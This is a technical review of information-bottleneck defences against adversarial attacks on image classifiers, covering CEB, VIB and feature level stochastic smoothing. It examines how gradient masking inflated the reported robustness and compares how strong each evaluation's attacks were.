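For CIFAR-10, Fischer and Alemi trained 25 WideResNet-28-10 CEB networks, with ρ from −1 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and an ordinary network for comparison. They trained each network for 1,500 passes through the data with AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image distortions. They also compared the CEB networks with the adversarially trained network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2017. The attack was 20-step PGD, under both the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit that was about equally hard for Madry's network.

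| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, ℓ∞ limit | PGD, L2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with batch normalisation | 97.3% | 0% | 73% |
| Ordinary, without batch normalisation | 94.4% | 8% | 66% |
| CEB, without batch normalisation | 93.9% to 95.1% | many above Madry's network | over 80% |
| Madry's adversarially trained network | 87.3% | about 46% | 45.7% |

Robust accuracy tended to rise as ρ fell. In a separate test of different perturbation sizes, every CEB network shown with ρ of 4 or less beat Madry's adversarially trained network across most of the range. If later tests had confirmed these figures, CEB would have provided robustness without the usual loss of accuracy on clean images, where Madry's network was about seven points worse.

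The networks with ρ of at least 1 learned, but the other eight collapsed to chance, even though training started with the bottleneck almost off and tightened it gradually. Fischer and Alemi attribute the collapse to insufficient capacity, consistent with the theory of learnability that Wu, Fischer and colleagues had developed for VIB. However, they report that in a test on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, a network with ρ = 0 made fewer errors than one with ρ = 5. Compression thus seemed to help most at levels just below those that made training fail.

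Batch normalisation had an even larger effect. It is a standard component that rescales the values inside a network using averages over a batch of images, and Fischer and Alemi removed it from all the networks in the main comparison. CEB versions of the same WideResNet that kept it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack. A bottleneck that blocked adversarial changes should not depend so heavily on a component elsewhere in the network. The dependence would make more sense if removing batch normalisation changed the shape of the loss and made the attack less effective.

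The L2 results support the same conclusion. Madry's network did worse than an ordinary one on an attack it had not trained against, which Fischer and Alemi took as evidence that adversarial training fails to generalise. But the attack more likely failed on the ordinary network, which had no defence and still classified 66% of images correctly under a white-box attack strong enough to bring a defended network below 46%.

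The small step size may have contributed. Each step was 4/3 of the limit divided by the number of steps, or about 0.53 on the scale of 0 to 255. Twenty steps could move a pixel by at most 10.7, just enough to reach the limit of 8 with little left for correcting a bad start. Ten steps of 2/255, the usual setting in adversarial training, can move a pixel by up to 20 on the same scale.

CEB had a more solid benefit on ImageNet. Fischer and Alemi trained 86 networks, and CEB improved clean accuracy by about 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points and reduced errors on corrupted images. These measurements involve no attacker, so masked gradients cannot inflate them. Under targeted PGD with a limit of 16/255, most of the smaller ResNet-50 networks stayed below 1% accuracy, while CEB raised the accuracy of a deeper ResNet-152 from 0.09% to 17.09%.

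### Transferred attacks

Fischer offered the best evidence at the time against the charge of gradient masking. It came from different, deeper CIFAR-10 networks (WideResNet-62-7), trained with a more elaborate version of CEB that also learns to match each label to its image within a batch. The most accurate network with ρ = 0 classified 97.51% of clean images correctly, and the most accurate one with ρ = 5 classified 97.06%. Under seven-step PGD, the ρ = 0 network beat Madry's at almost every perturbation size, the exceptions being ℓ∞ limits between about 2/255 and 7/255.

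Fischer then built adversarial images on two other networks, the CEB network with ρ = 5 and Madry's, and tested them on the ρ = 0 network. That network resisted these transferred images even better than it resisted the direct attack. Since a transferred attack never uses its target's gradients, Fischer concluded that the network was not masking its gradients.

This test can't establish that the direct attack is strong. If transferred images had fooled the network more often than the direct attack did, the direct attack would certainly have been missing adversarial images. The opposite result is expected for almost any network, with or without gradient masking, because an image tuned to one network usually loses some of its effect on another. It rules out a direct attack so poor that images made for another network do better, but both attacks could still be far from the best possible one.

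The choice of source networks also made the test easy to pass. The CEB network with ρ = 5 was trained with the same kind of loss as the target, so if CEB training masks gradients, seven steps of PGD probably produced weak images on the source too. Madry's network has useful gradients, but adversarial training makes a network rely on different features, so images that fool it may not fool a CEB network. An ordinary network of the same architecture would have been a useful third source. A query-only attack or an attack with many restarts would have tested the target directly.

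The same work compared CEB with VIB, using 60 networks trained on Fashion-MNIST. CEB was more accurate and more robust at every ρ, but the measure of robustness was lenient. The attack tried to turn each image into "trouser", and Fischer counted only changes to that class as successful attacks. If the attack turned a coat into a shirt, the classifier was wrong, but the result still counted as a success for the defence. VIB's "soccer ball" test had the same problem. The difference between the two methods was less clear under a Carlini-Wagner attack, which succeeded on 100% of images against the ordinary network and on 35.8% against both VIB and CEB at ρ = 0.

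### Handwritten digits again

Alemi worked on the 2021 re-evaluation with four researchers from DeepMind and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics. Korshunova and colleagues started from the original VIB code and rebuilt its MNIST network. For each value of β, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed. All of the networks classified between 98.2% and 98.9% of clean images correctly.

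Under FGSM, VIB again looked much better than an ordinary network, with the largest gain at β = 0.01. But some VIB networks were still well above 10% accuracy when FGSM could change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Changes of that size can turn every image the same flat grey, so FGSM was clearly missing attacks that would have succeeded.

Korshunova and colleagues then ran PGD on the β = 0.01 networks, with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a perturbation limit of 0.2, and varied the number of random restarts. Accuracy fell to zero as the restarts increased. At the smaller limit of 0.1, VIB was more robust than the ordinary network with few restarts but became less robust once there were enough of them.

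### CIFAR-10 under stronger attacks

For CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues used a ResNet-18 encoder followed by the same small network as on MNIST. They trained each model for 1,000 passes through the data, again with ten seeds per setting. They left out runs that collapsed to chance accuracy, mostly at ρ = 1, and the remaining networks all had clean accuracy above 90%.

The 2021 re-evaluation began with a weak attack, 20 steps of PGD from a single starting point. Some ordinary networks, trained without a bottleneck, adversarial training or other regularisation, scored higher than the 45.8% reported for Madry's adversarially trained network. These overfitted ResNet-18s are not considered robust, so the attack cannot reliably rank networks by robustness. It is also similar to the attack used for CEB's main result in 2020. More restarts substantially lowered the scores of CEB networks, as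 they had on MNIST.

The final test combined three attacks:

- AutoPGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, with the usual cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and 5 restarts.
- AutoPGD with a loss based on differences between class scores, also with 100 steps and 5 restarts.
- MultiTargeted, which aims at the wrong classes one by one, with 200 steps and 10 restarts.

An image that survived had withstood about 3,000 gradient steps instead of 20. Every ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero. The accuracy of the CEB networks varied widely with the random seed, even with identical settings. The best one plotted, with ρ = 2, kept 15.8% accuracy.

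The 15.8% is far below the 44.04% that PGD adversarial training achieves under AutoAttack on the public leaderboard, though that result used a larger network. The 15.8% is the best result from many trained networks, and it is an upper bound. The combined test left out Square, a query-only attack that might have lowered the figure further. On the other hand, Korshunova and colleagues did not attack the wide networks of 2020, so nobody has directly measured how much of those networks' robustness was real.

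The variation between seeds makes the result hard to interpret. Some seeds may have produced networks that are truly a little more robust, while others may only have produced loss surfaces on which even a 3,000-step attack fails to find adversarial images that exist. Korshunova and colleagues suggested that poor initialisation and the general difficulty of training bottleneck networks could cause the variation, and acknowledged that an imperfect attack could account for part of it.

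### Flat loss surfaces

The 2021 re-evaluation included plots of the best CEB network's loss around several test images, such as a truck, a frog and an aeroplane, to investigate why the attacks struggled. Each plot covered the allowed range of 8/255 in two directions, one of them chosen either by PGD or at random. The surfaces were mostly flat, whereas adversarially trained networks normally have smooth surfaces with a visible slope that an attack can climb.

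The loss surface can be flat around an image even when the image is close to being misclassified. Cross-entropy depends on the probability of the correct class, which hardly changes when the classifier is very confident. Suppose the correct class's score, before the softmax, is 20 above each of the nine others. The loss is then about 0.00000002. If an attack cuts the lead by a quarter, to 15, the loss is still only about 0.000003, and the change is too small to see on a plot.

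PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, so a tiny gradient still produces a full-sized step. But on such a plateau, the direction of that step may reflect rounding error or a small local variation in the loss that doesn't help the attack. A loss based on the difference between class scores avoids this problem because it reflects the full drop from 20 to 15. This is why the two attacks in the combined test that don't use cross-entropy matter so much for CEB.

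CEB training may encourage this kind of confidence. Its penalty packs each class tightly around its centre but leaves the centres free to move apart, which lets the head assign very high probabilities to training images. Korshunova and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they pointed out that the bottleneck loss has no term for errors near a training image, so the network can put its decision boundaries anywhere. Adversarial training includes such a term. Based on the plots, they thought CEB might offer real robustness at perturbation limits much smaller than 8/255.

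### A problem with two features

Gradient masking makes it difficult to tell what a bottleneck network has learned from real images. Korshunova and colleagues therefore built a problem small enough to understand completely. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has two features:

- x₁ always has the same sign as y, and its size is uniform between 0 and 10.
- x₂ has the same sign as y 90% of the time, and its size is uniform between 0 and 1.

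The sign of x₁ alone gives the label every time. An ideal bottleneck would pass on that one bit and discard x₂, which adds no further information about the label. It would also be robust, since an attacker who can shift a feature by at most 1 can change the sign of x₁ in only the 10% of cases where x₁ is close to zero. The same shift nearly always changes the sign of x₂.

A classifier that uses both features might predict +1 when x₁ + 5x₂ is positive. It gets 97.5% of clean examples right, so ordinary testing barely reveals its mistake. For an example with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0.5, the sum is 4.5 and the prediction is correct. Subtracting 1 from x₂ brings the sum to −0.5 and flips the prediction. This attack on x₂ alone fools the classifier on 30% of examples. It would not change any prediction made by a classifier that ignores x₂.

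A VIB network with two latent variables did not learn to ignore x₂, and this simple attack fooled it. The information-theoretic argument is sound here and the ideal solution is robust, but training did not find that solution. Korshunova and colleagues listed several possible reasons, including the optimiser, the use of bounds in place of exact information and the competition between the two terms of the loss, but did not establish which was the cause. The hope for VIB and CEB on images is that compression will make the network drop its fragile features. If that does not happen reliably with two features and a perfect predictor, there is little reason to assume that it happens with 3,072 pixel values.

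VIB did better on a second toy problem, borrowed from earlier work on the conflict between accuracy and robustness. One feature matches the label 95% of the time. Another hundred features are individually weak, each with a mean of 0.3 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1, but averaging them predicts the label almost perfectly. An attacker who can shift each feature by 0.6 can reverse the direction of all hundred means. VIB lost some clean accuracy but became more robust than an ordinary linear classifier, though only when it predicted from random latent samples rather than the latent mean. Korshunova and colleagues also noted doubts about whether this problem resembles real images.

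### The conclusion of 2021

Korshunova and colleagues concluded that "information bottlenecks alone are not a strong defense strategy" and that gradient masking had probably influenced the earlier results. They found it "inconclusive" whether VIB and CEB are more robust than an undefended network. On MNIST, the advantage disappeared when attacks used restarts. On CIFAR-10, some CEB networks were significantly better than the ordinary ones under the strongest attack, but others with the same settings were not, for unexplained reasons.

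The 2021 re-evaluation recommends basic checks for gradient masking in future work on bottlenecks, especially when comparing a bottleneck with adversarial training. It also suggests combining bottlenecks with adversarial training or with a penalty on the curvature of the loss.

### Bottleneck papers since the re-evaluation

Some later work did include checks. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) lists several: 20-step PGD beats FGSM, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and an unbounded attack brings accuracy down to chance or zero. These checks can catch an obvious failure, but they don't include restarts or a loss that avoids the plateau. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence based on injected noise that passes all five items of a standard checklist, even though its robustness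 comes mainly from masked gradients.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 that claim robustness from the bottleneck itself have mostly used weaker tests than those of 2021. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* uses only FGSM. On CIFAR-10, it reports 49.6% accuracy for its own method and 36.6% for plain VIB at a perturbation limit of 0.2 (51/255), more than six times the usual limit. Nothing in VIB's earlier results suggests it could withstand perturbations that large. Its accuracy here is a sign that the attack is too weak, which also casts doubt on the new method's result, since it comes from the same attack.

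The recent method closest to CEB is a bottleneck for spiking neural networks, whose units exchange on-off pulses over several time steps. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (Zha, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives each class a learned centre and variance. With four time steps, the CIFAR-10 network had 89.69% clean accuracy and 26.65% accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 0.02% under PGD for an ordinary spiking network. With eight time steps, accuracy under PGD was only 16.09%.

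PGD beat FGSM on this network, as expected. But Zha and colleagues do not report using restarts, AutoAttack or transferred images, and these checks matter more for spiking networks than for most others. A pulse is either on or off, so it has no useful derivative, and the attacker must replace it with a smooth approximation. A poor approximation weakens the attack. Zha and colleagues caution that their results do not show an advantage over adversarial training.

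A similar problem arises outside image classification. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) reports that a bottleneck with a discrete set of codes makes classifiers of radio signals significantly more robust to white-box attacks. But choosing the nearest code is another step without a useful derivative, and such steps are a well-known way to mask gradients by accident.

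*The Supervised Information Bottleneck* (Weingarten, Yakhini and Butman, 2025), which modifies VIB, repeats in its abstract the claim that variational bottlenecks improve robustness. A reviewer of the paper asked for experiments with PGD and AutoAttack.

The bottleneck has done poorly as a defence when researchers with no stake in its success have used strong attacks. *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) studied face-recognition networks trained to protect the privacy of their training images. One of the methods penalises the mutual information between images and internal features, as VIB does. Its accuracy under the full AutoAttack at about 8/255 was between 0% and 0.4% on two datasets and two architectures.

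At a limit of 0.0025, less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale, the penalty helped on one dataset and hurt on the other. At 0.0005 it hurt in all four cases. Part of the loss at small limits may not be due to the attack. On one dataset, a change of 0.00001, which should be harmless, lowered accuracy from 80% to 57%. If the network predicts from random samples, samples that happen to give wrong predictions could cause such a drop. Randomness cannot explain the near-zero scores at 8/255, where the undefended networks also scored zero.

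Compression without noise does no better. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with an internal layer of varying width. Narrowing this layer to a fifth of its full width lowered accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 77.2% to 50.2%. Accuracy under attack was low at every width. A narrow layer is a cruder form of compression than a KL penalty, but if discarding information were enough to remove fragile features, narrowing the layer should have improved accuracy under attack at least somewhat.

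One recent method with "information bottleneck" in its name does remain robust under AutoAttack. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, report 51.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 84.02% clean accuracy, for a small ResNet-18. Their network has no random layer and no prior. It is the student of a large network trained with TRADES, and the "compression" term makes its internal features resemble the teacher's. The student is also adversarially trained, so its robustness has two sources other than a bottleneck. The earlier version of the method, with only the robust teacher, scored 51.81%, and 51.93% after Takahashi and colleagues removed the module that decides which teacher layers each student layer should copy.

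## Feature level stochastic smoothing: how it is trained and how it predicts

*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2021) joins a stochastic latent layer to adversarial training. Korshunova and colleagues suggested combining bottlenecks with adversarial training the same year. Addepalli and colleagues, at the Indian Institute of Science, wanted smoother decision boundaries and a usable measure of confidence, and did not start from information theory. Feature level stochastic smoothing (FLSS) has the same fixed prior as VIB, the standard normal distribution, but it trains on adversarial images as well as clean ones. It predicts by a vote over 100 random samples and can decline to classify an image when the vote is too scattered.

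### A ResNet-18 with a random layer

The encoder is the convolutional part of a ResNet-18. In an ordinary ResNet-18, a single linear layer turns the output of this part into class scores. FLSS inserts an extra layer of 1×1 convolutions, which computes a vector of 512 means and a vector of 512 variances. The network then draws a sample by reparameterisation, z = μ + σε, and passes its 512 values to the head. (Addepalli and colleagues write Σ for the second vector and call it a variance. Since it multiplies the noise directly, it acts as the standard deviation σ.)

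The head can have several layers, but the main experiments used one to keep the network similar to the ordinary ResNet-18s it was compared with. According to the *Supplementary Material* (2021), adding another layer raised robust accuracy by about half a percentage point.

The extra layer adds about 4.7% to the number of parameters. It turns 512 features into 1,024 outputs, so it has 512 × 1,024 weights, or about 524,000. An ordinary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 11.17 million parameters, according to *A Pre-defined Sparse Kernel Based Convolution for Deep CNNs* (2019).

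### One training iteration

Training goes through the images in batches of 128 and updates the weights twice per batch, first on adversarial images and then on clean ones. For a single image x, the steps are:

1. Draw one noise vector ε from the standard normal distribution. Shift each pixel value of x by a random amount of up to 8/255 to get a starting point for the attack.
2. Take ten PGD steps that raise the cross-entropy, using the same ε each time. The result is the adversarial image x̃.
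3. Take an eleventh step that changes the weights instead of the image, again with the same ε, in a direction that raises the training loss.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on x̃, still with the same ε.
5. Draw a new noise vector ε′ and update the weights to lower the loss on the clean image x.

The eleventh step is adversarial weight perturbation. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) limits the change in each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. Training computes the gradient at the perturbed weights, then removes the perturbation and applies the gradient to the original weights.

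Addepalli and colleagues hold ε fixed for all eleven steps, which makes the network deterministic during the attack and keeps the objective consistent. Each value of ε defines a slightly different classifier. For a latent variable with μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, for example, the head receives 0.7 if ε is 1 and −0.3 if ε is −1. If ε were redrawn at every step, the loss function would change during the attack, and one step could undo the progress made by the previous one.

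The drawback is that the adversarial image is tuned to one noise draw, unlike in an EOT attack. FLSS training relies on giving each image new noise each time it is used, and on a loss term that ties the prediction from a sample to the prediction from the mean.

Each training iteration takes at least 13 forward and backward passes: ten to perturb the image, one to perturb the weights and two for the updates. Plain adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes 11.

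Training runs for 120 passes through the data. Addepalli and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for validation and kept the version of the network that classified those images most accurately under a seven-step PGD attack. For this check, they switched the noise off and predicted from the mean, although the finished classifier predicts by voting.

### The four KL terms

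Besides cross-entropy, the two losses contain four KL divergences. KL₁ and KL₂ compare distributions of latent codes, and KL₃ and KL₄ compare class probabilities. Writing CE for cross-entropy, the loss for the adversarial update is

L = CE(x̃, ε) + 0.01·KL₁ + KL₂ + 0.1·KL₃,

and the loss for the clean update is

L = CE(x, ε′) + 0.01·KL₁ + KL₄.

| Term | What it compares | Weight | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
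| KL₁ | Encoder's distribution for the clean image, and the standard normal prior | 0.01 | Both |
| KL₂ | Encoder's distributions for the adversarial image and the clean image | 1 | Adversarial |
| KL₃ | Class probabilities for the adversarial image, with and without sampling | 0.1 | Adversarial |
| KL₄ | Class probabilities for the clean image, with and without sampling | 1 | Clean |

Addepalli and colleagues tuned the weights only in powers of ten and used the same values for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

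**KL₁**, the penalty from the variational autoencoder, is meant to make the features follow a known distribution that the network can sample from. It applies to the clean image even in the adversarial update.

Its weight is the smallest of the four, a hundredth of the weight on cross-entropy, KL₂ or KL₄. A latent variable with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 has a KL divergence of 0.82 nats from the prior, which adds only 0.008 to the loss. But the closed-form penalty is a sum over 512 variables, and if all of them had these values, they would add about 4.2. The weight equals the β of 0.01 in VIB's ImageNet experiment, although VIB had no other KL terms competing with the prior.

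**KL₂** keeps the adversarial image's code close to the clean image's code. Addepalli and colleagues include it to help the encoder learn a smooth mapping within the perturbation limit around each image. KL₂ compares the codes before they reach the head, whereas the similar term in TRADES compares class probabilities.

Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive the general formula step by step. For one latent variable, with subscript a for the adversarial image and c for the clean one, it gives

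KL₂ = ln(σ_c/σ_a) + (σ_a² + (μ_a − μ_c)²) / (2σ_c²) − ½.

When the two standard deviations are equal, KL₂ is the squared shift in the mean divided by 2σ². If an attack moves the mean from 1 to 1.5 and σ is 0.5, KL₂ is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 nats. If σ is 0.1, the same shift gives a KL₂ of 12.5 nats. Training can lower KL₂ by making the encoder less sensitive to the attack or by increasing the noise.

KL₂ depends only on the size of the shift relative to the noise. Multiplying both means and σ by ten, to 10, 15 and 5, leaves it at 0.5 nats. If the head's weights also shrink by a factor of ten, the class scores stay the same, and so do the cross-entropy, KL₃ and KL₄. But KL₁ for the clean image rises from 0.82 to about 60 nats. Apart from weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, KL₁ is the only part of the training objective that sets the scale of the codes. Even a small weight on KL₁ may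 be enough for that, because no other loss term opposes it. Keeping the classes' codes close together is harder, because cross-entropy opposes the prior there.

**KL₃ and KL₄** make the prediction from a random sample agree with the prediction from the mean. Suppose the mean code of a clean image gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while a sampled code gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is

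0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31 nats.

KL₄ adds all of this to the loss. For an adversarial image with the same probabilities, KL₃ adds only 0.03.

Addepalli and colleagues gave KL₄ the larger weight so that the finished classifier would reject fewer clean images. The classifier rejects an image when the samples disagree too much, and KL₄ penalises disagreement on clean images. The low weight on KL₃ also makes sense, though they do not give this explanation, because disagreement on an adversarial image is useful if it leads the classifier to reject one it would otherwise misclassify.

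These two terms also push the network to reduce the effect of the noise. It can lower them by shrinking σ, by moving the mean code away from the decision boundary, or by making the head insensitive to the directions in which the noise is largest. KL₁ discourages the first two.

### Predicting by vote

To classify an image, FLSS runs the encoder once to get μ and σ. It then draws 100 noise vectors, forms a code from each and passes each code through the head. Each code counts as one vote for the class to which the head gives the highest probability, and FLSS predicts the class with the most votes. This is usually called a majority vote, although the winning class does not need more than half the votes.

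The procedure resembles randomised smoothing, which adds normally distributed noise to the pixels, with the same strength for every image, and predicts the class that the network returns most often. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a tight guarantee that no change to the image within a certain L2 distance can alter that prediction. FLSS adds the noise to the features instead, and the encoder sets its strength separately for each image and feature. Addepalli and colleagues do not offer a comparable guarantee for FLSS.

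Training uses the noise at its normal scale, but at test time the user can multiply it, which gives a different balance between robustness and clean accuracy. Addepalli and colleagues mainly used a factor of two:

z = μ + 2σε.

They found that larger factors brought no further improvement.

Doubling the noise scale spreads out the votes. In the earlier toy case, where μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and z above zero means class A, about 98 of 100 samples vote for A at the normal scale and about 84 at double the scale. Class A still wins by a wide margin, but the vote now better distinguishes this image from one whose mean is further from the boundary. With μ = 2, nearly all samples vote for A at the normal scale and about 98 of 100 do at double the scale. With many classes, though, stronger noise can also change which class wins.

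### Rejecting an image

The number of votes for the winning class serves as a measure of confidence. On CIFAR-10, FLSS accepts an image only if the winner has at least 33 of the 100 votes. Here are three possible results for a picture of a cat:

| Votes | Result |
|---|---|
| Cat 31, dog 27, frog 18, deer 14, horse 10 | Rejected |
| Cat 34, dog 33, frog 20, deer 13 | Accepted as a cat |
| Dog 51, cat 49 | Accepted as a dog, wrongly |

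In the first case, the classifier returns no label even though the leading class is correct. In the second, it accepts the image even though cat leads by only one vote. The rule depends only on how many votes the leading class gets, not on its margin over the runner-up.

FLSS can therefore reject a CIFAR-10 image only if its votes fall on at least four classes. If the image is on the border between two classes and they split the votes, the winner has at least 50, so the image passes. The winner of a three-way split has at least 34 votes, which is also enough to pass. On CIFAR-100 the winner needs at least 24 votes, so a rejection requires votes for at least five classes.

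Addepalli and colleagues set these thresholds by limiting how many correct predictions on clean images the classifier could reject. The limit was 10% of the whole test set, or 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. They chose the thresholds using the test images themselves and applied the same criterion to the competing methods to make the comparison fair. They note that in practice a developer could use a separate validation set.

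The limit matters for the intended uses, such as self-driving cars. A car whose classifier often rejects images can be dangerous at speed, because the driver may not be able to take over in time. Rejecting images based on the average class probabilities over the samples also improved robust accuracy, but less than the vote did.

### Why 100 samples cost so little

Addepalli and colleagues found that computation increased by about 2% when they processed the 100 samples in parallel on an Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card. The increase is small because the random layer is almost at the end of the network, so only the small head runs 100 times.

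A one-layer head for ten classes multiplies 512 values by ten sets of weights, which takes 5,120 multiplications per sample, or 512,000 for a hundred samples. A full pass through an ordinary ResNet-18 takes about 559 million operations, according to *A Pre-defined Sparse Kernel Based Convolution for Deep CNNs*, so the repeated passes through the head add about 0.1%. Generating the noise and moving data probably account for much of the rest of the measured 2%.

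Randomised smoothing needs far more computation for the same number of votes. It adds noise to the pixels, so each of the 100 samples requires a full pass through the network.

### Making the predictions repeatable

With fresh noise for each query, the classifier can give different answers for the same image. Suppose the leading class would win 33% of an unlimited number of votes. In a set of 100 votes, its count typically varies by about five either way, so the classifier would accept the image about half the time and reject it otherwise.

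A simple remedy is to draw the 100 noise vectors once, store them, and use the same set for every image. The code still depends on the image through μ and σ, but the same image always gets the same votes. Addepalli and colleagues used a fixed set for each attack when they ran a series of attacks on one image. With fresh noise each time, the classifier would probably reject even an unaltered image at least once if it evaluated the image often enough.

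Drawing more samples also makes predictions more stable, but takes more computation. Increasing the number of votes from 100 to 10,000 reduces the random variation in the winning class's share from about 4.7 percentage points to about 0.5.

Addepalli and colleagues considered 100 samples sufficient. Using a statistical test on the vote counts of the top two classes, they put the probability of a wrong prediction for an image "claimed to be correct" at 0.0045. The acceptance rule alone cannot ensure a probability this low, because it would accept a result of 34 votes to 33, which a new set of draws could easily reverse.

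### The smoothing claim

The method is named for the smoother decision boundaries that voting is meant to produce. Addepalli and colleagues argue that the decision boundaries of standard classifiers in feature space "tend to be highly non-smooth", mainly because the networks have so many parameters. They say this leads to poor generalisation, especially on images unlike those in the training set. FLSS predicts from an average over randomised feature vectors, which they say smooths the boundaries and improves generalisation.

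A diagram illustrates the idea with an image whose features fall just inside the region of a wrong class, where the boundary is jagged. A standard classifier uses the class at that exact point, so it gets the image wrong. Most of the surrounding area belongs to the correct class, so most random samples land there and the vote is correct.

Addepalli's later doctoral thesis, *Efficient and Effective Algorithms for Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, makes the same claim and presents FLSS as a way to ease the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. According to the thesis, the randomness smooths the boundaries and identifies low-confidence predictions to reject, which improves accuracy on the clean and adversarial images that the classifier accepts.

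## Feature level stochastic smoothing: gains, costs and attack tests

When FLSS labels every image, its robust accuracy is about one percentage point higher than the best comparable network's on CIFAR-10 and almost the same on CIFAR-100. When it can reject images, the lead grows to three or four points. In both cases it labels fewer clean images correctly. Addepalli and colleagues attacked it in many more ways than the developers of VIB and CEB did theirs, but left out the combination most likely to lower its scores.

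### Results without rejection

The comparison covers three deterministic defences: PGD adversarial training, TRADES and AWP. All the networks were ResNet-18s. Addepalli and colleagues ran six attacks on each, with 100 steps and the usual limit of 8/255, and counted an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under all six.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
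|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 83.80% | 49.07% | 56.13% | 25.40% |
| TRADES | 81.77% | 49.43% | 57.84% | 24.33% |
| AWP | 80.58% | 49.80% | 58.21% | 25.16% |
| FLSS, from the mean | 80.51% | 50.64% | 51.86% | 25.57% |
| FLSS, vote with doubled noise | 77.68% | 51.00% | 47.50% | 25.57% |

The paper reports the same four figures for FLSS with noise at the standard scale as for prediction from the mean. Voting with random noise would be unlikely to match them to a hundredth of a point on two datasets, so the FLSS figures probably come from the mean as well.

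On CIFAR-10, the fairest comparison with AWP uses FLSS's prediction from the mean, because the two networks then have almost the same clean accuracy. Under attack, FLSS leads by 0.84 points, or 84 of the 10,000 test images. Doubling the noise and voting classifies another 36 attacked images correctly, but 283 fewer clean ones. Changing the TRADES coefficient can also trade clean accuracy for robustness, so a gain made this way is weak evidence that the random layer helps.

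The trade-off is much worse on CIFAR-100. Under attack, FLSS correctly classifies 17 more images than PGD adversarial training, but its clean accuracy is 4.3 points lower using the mean and 8.6 points lower with voting. The paper gives one figure per method, with no spread over repeated training runs, and retraining the networks could easily erase a 17-image lead.

Larger networks and extra training images made far more difference at the time. The top entry on the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues published in 2021 had 66.56% robust accuracy and 92.23% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

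### Results with rejection

A classifier that can reject images needs a different measure of robustness. Addepalli and colleagues sort the test images by the outcome of the six attacks. The table shows the results for FLSS and for its strongest competitor on each dataset. The third row follows from the first two.

| Share of test images | AWP, CIFAR-10 | FLSS, CIFAR-10 | PGD training, CIFAR-100 | FLSS, CIFAR-100 |
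|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted and correct under every attack | 44.06% | 43.16% | 23.30% | 22.01% |
| Accepted and wrong under at least one attack | 39.05% | 33.69% | 66.08% | 51.46% |
| Neither | 16.89% | 23.15% | 10.62% | 26.53% |
| Robust accuracy after rejection | 53.01% | 56.16% | 26.06% | 29.95% |

Robust accuracy after rejection is the first row divided by the sum of the first two. For FLSS on CIFAR-10 this is 43.16 / (43.16 + 33.69), or 56.16%. The denominator leaves out the images in the third row, which are rejected under at least one attack and never accepted with a wrong label under any attack. The share of the test set it covers therefore varies by method, from 77% for FLSS to 83% for AWP.

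FLSS always accepts and correctly labels slightly fewer images than AWP does, and its lead comes from replacing some wrong labels with rejections. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong label is than a rejection. Suppose a wrong label has a penalty of 1 and a forced rejection has a penalty of c. Per 100 images, the total penalty is then 39.05 + 16.89c for AWP and 33.69 + 23.15c for FLSS, so FLSS is better if c is below about 0.86. In most applications, c is probably lower than that.

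This calculation covers only images under attack, but FLSS also rejects more clean images. If every method rejects as many correct predictions as the rule allows (10% of the clean test set), the published accuracies imply that FLSS rejects about 24% of clean CIFAR-10 images and AWP about 21%. On CIFAR-100, FLSS would reject about half and AWP about 35%. FLSS would then accept and correctly label only about 38% of clean CIFAR-100 images, compared with 48% for AWP. Its accuracy on the images it accepts is similar to AWP's (74.35% against 74.31%) because it accepts fewer of them.

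Setting the threshold on the test images probably matters less, because the threshold is a whole number of votes chosen from clean images, so there is little room to tune it to the attacks. The competing methods reject images by softmax confidence, the probability of the predicted class. When FLSS also used that rule, without the doubled noise, it scored 54.06% after rejection. About one point of its three-point lead over AWP therefore comes from the trained network and two from voting with doubled noise.

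### How the lead shrank from nine points to three

Addepalli and colleagues first tried five attacks: plain PGD, the two versions of AutoPGD, FAB and Square. On CIFAR-10, FLSS scored 72.40% after rejection and AWP 63.38%, a lead of nine points. For the main results they dropped FAB and Square and added three attacks that maximise the margin between a wrong class's score and the correct one's, namely PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss and two versions of GAMA, an attack from their own group. Against this set, FLSS fell by 16.2 points and AWP by 10.4, and the lead shrank to 3.15 points.

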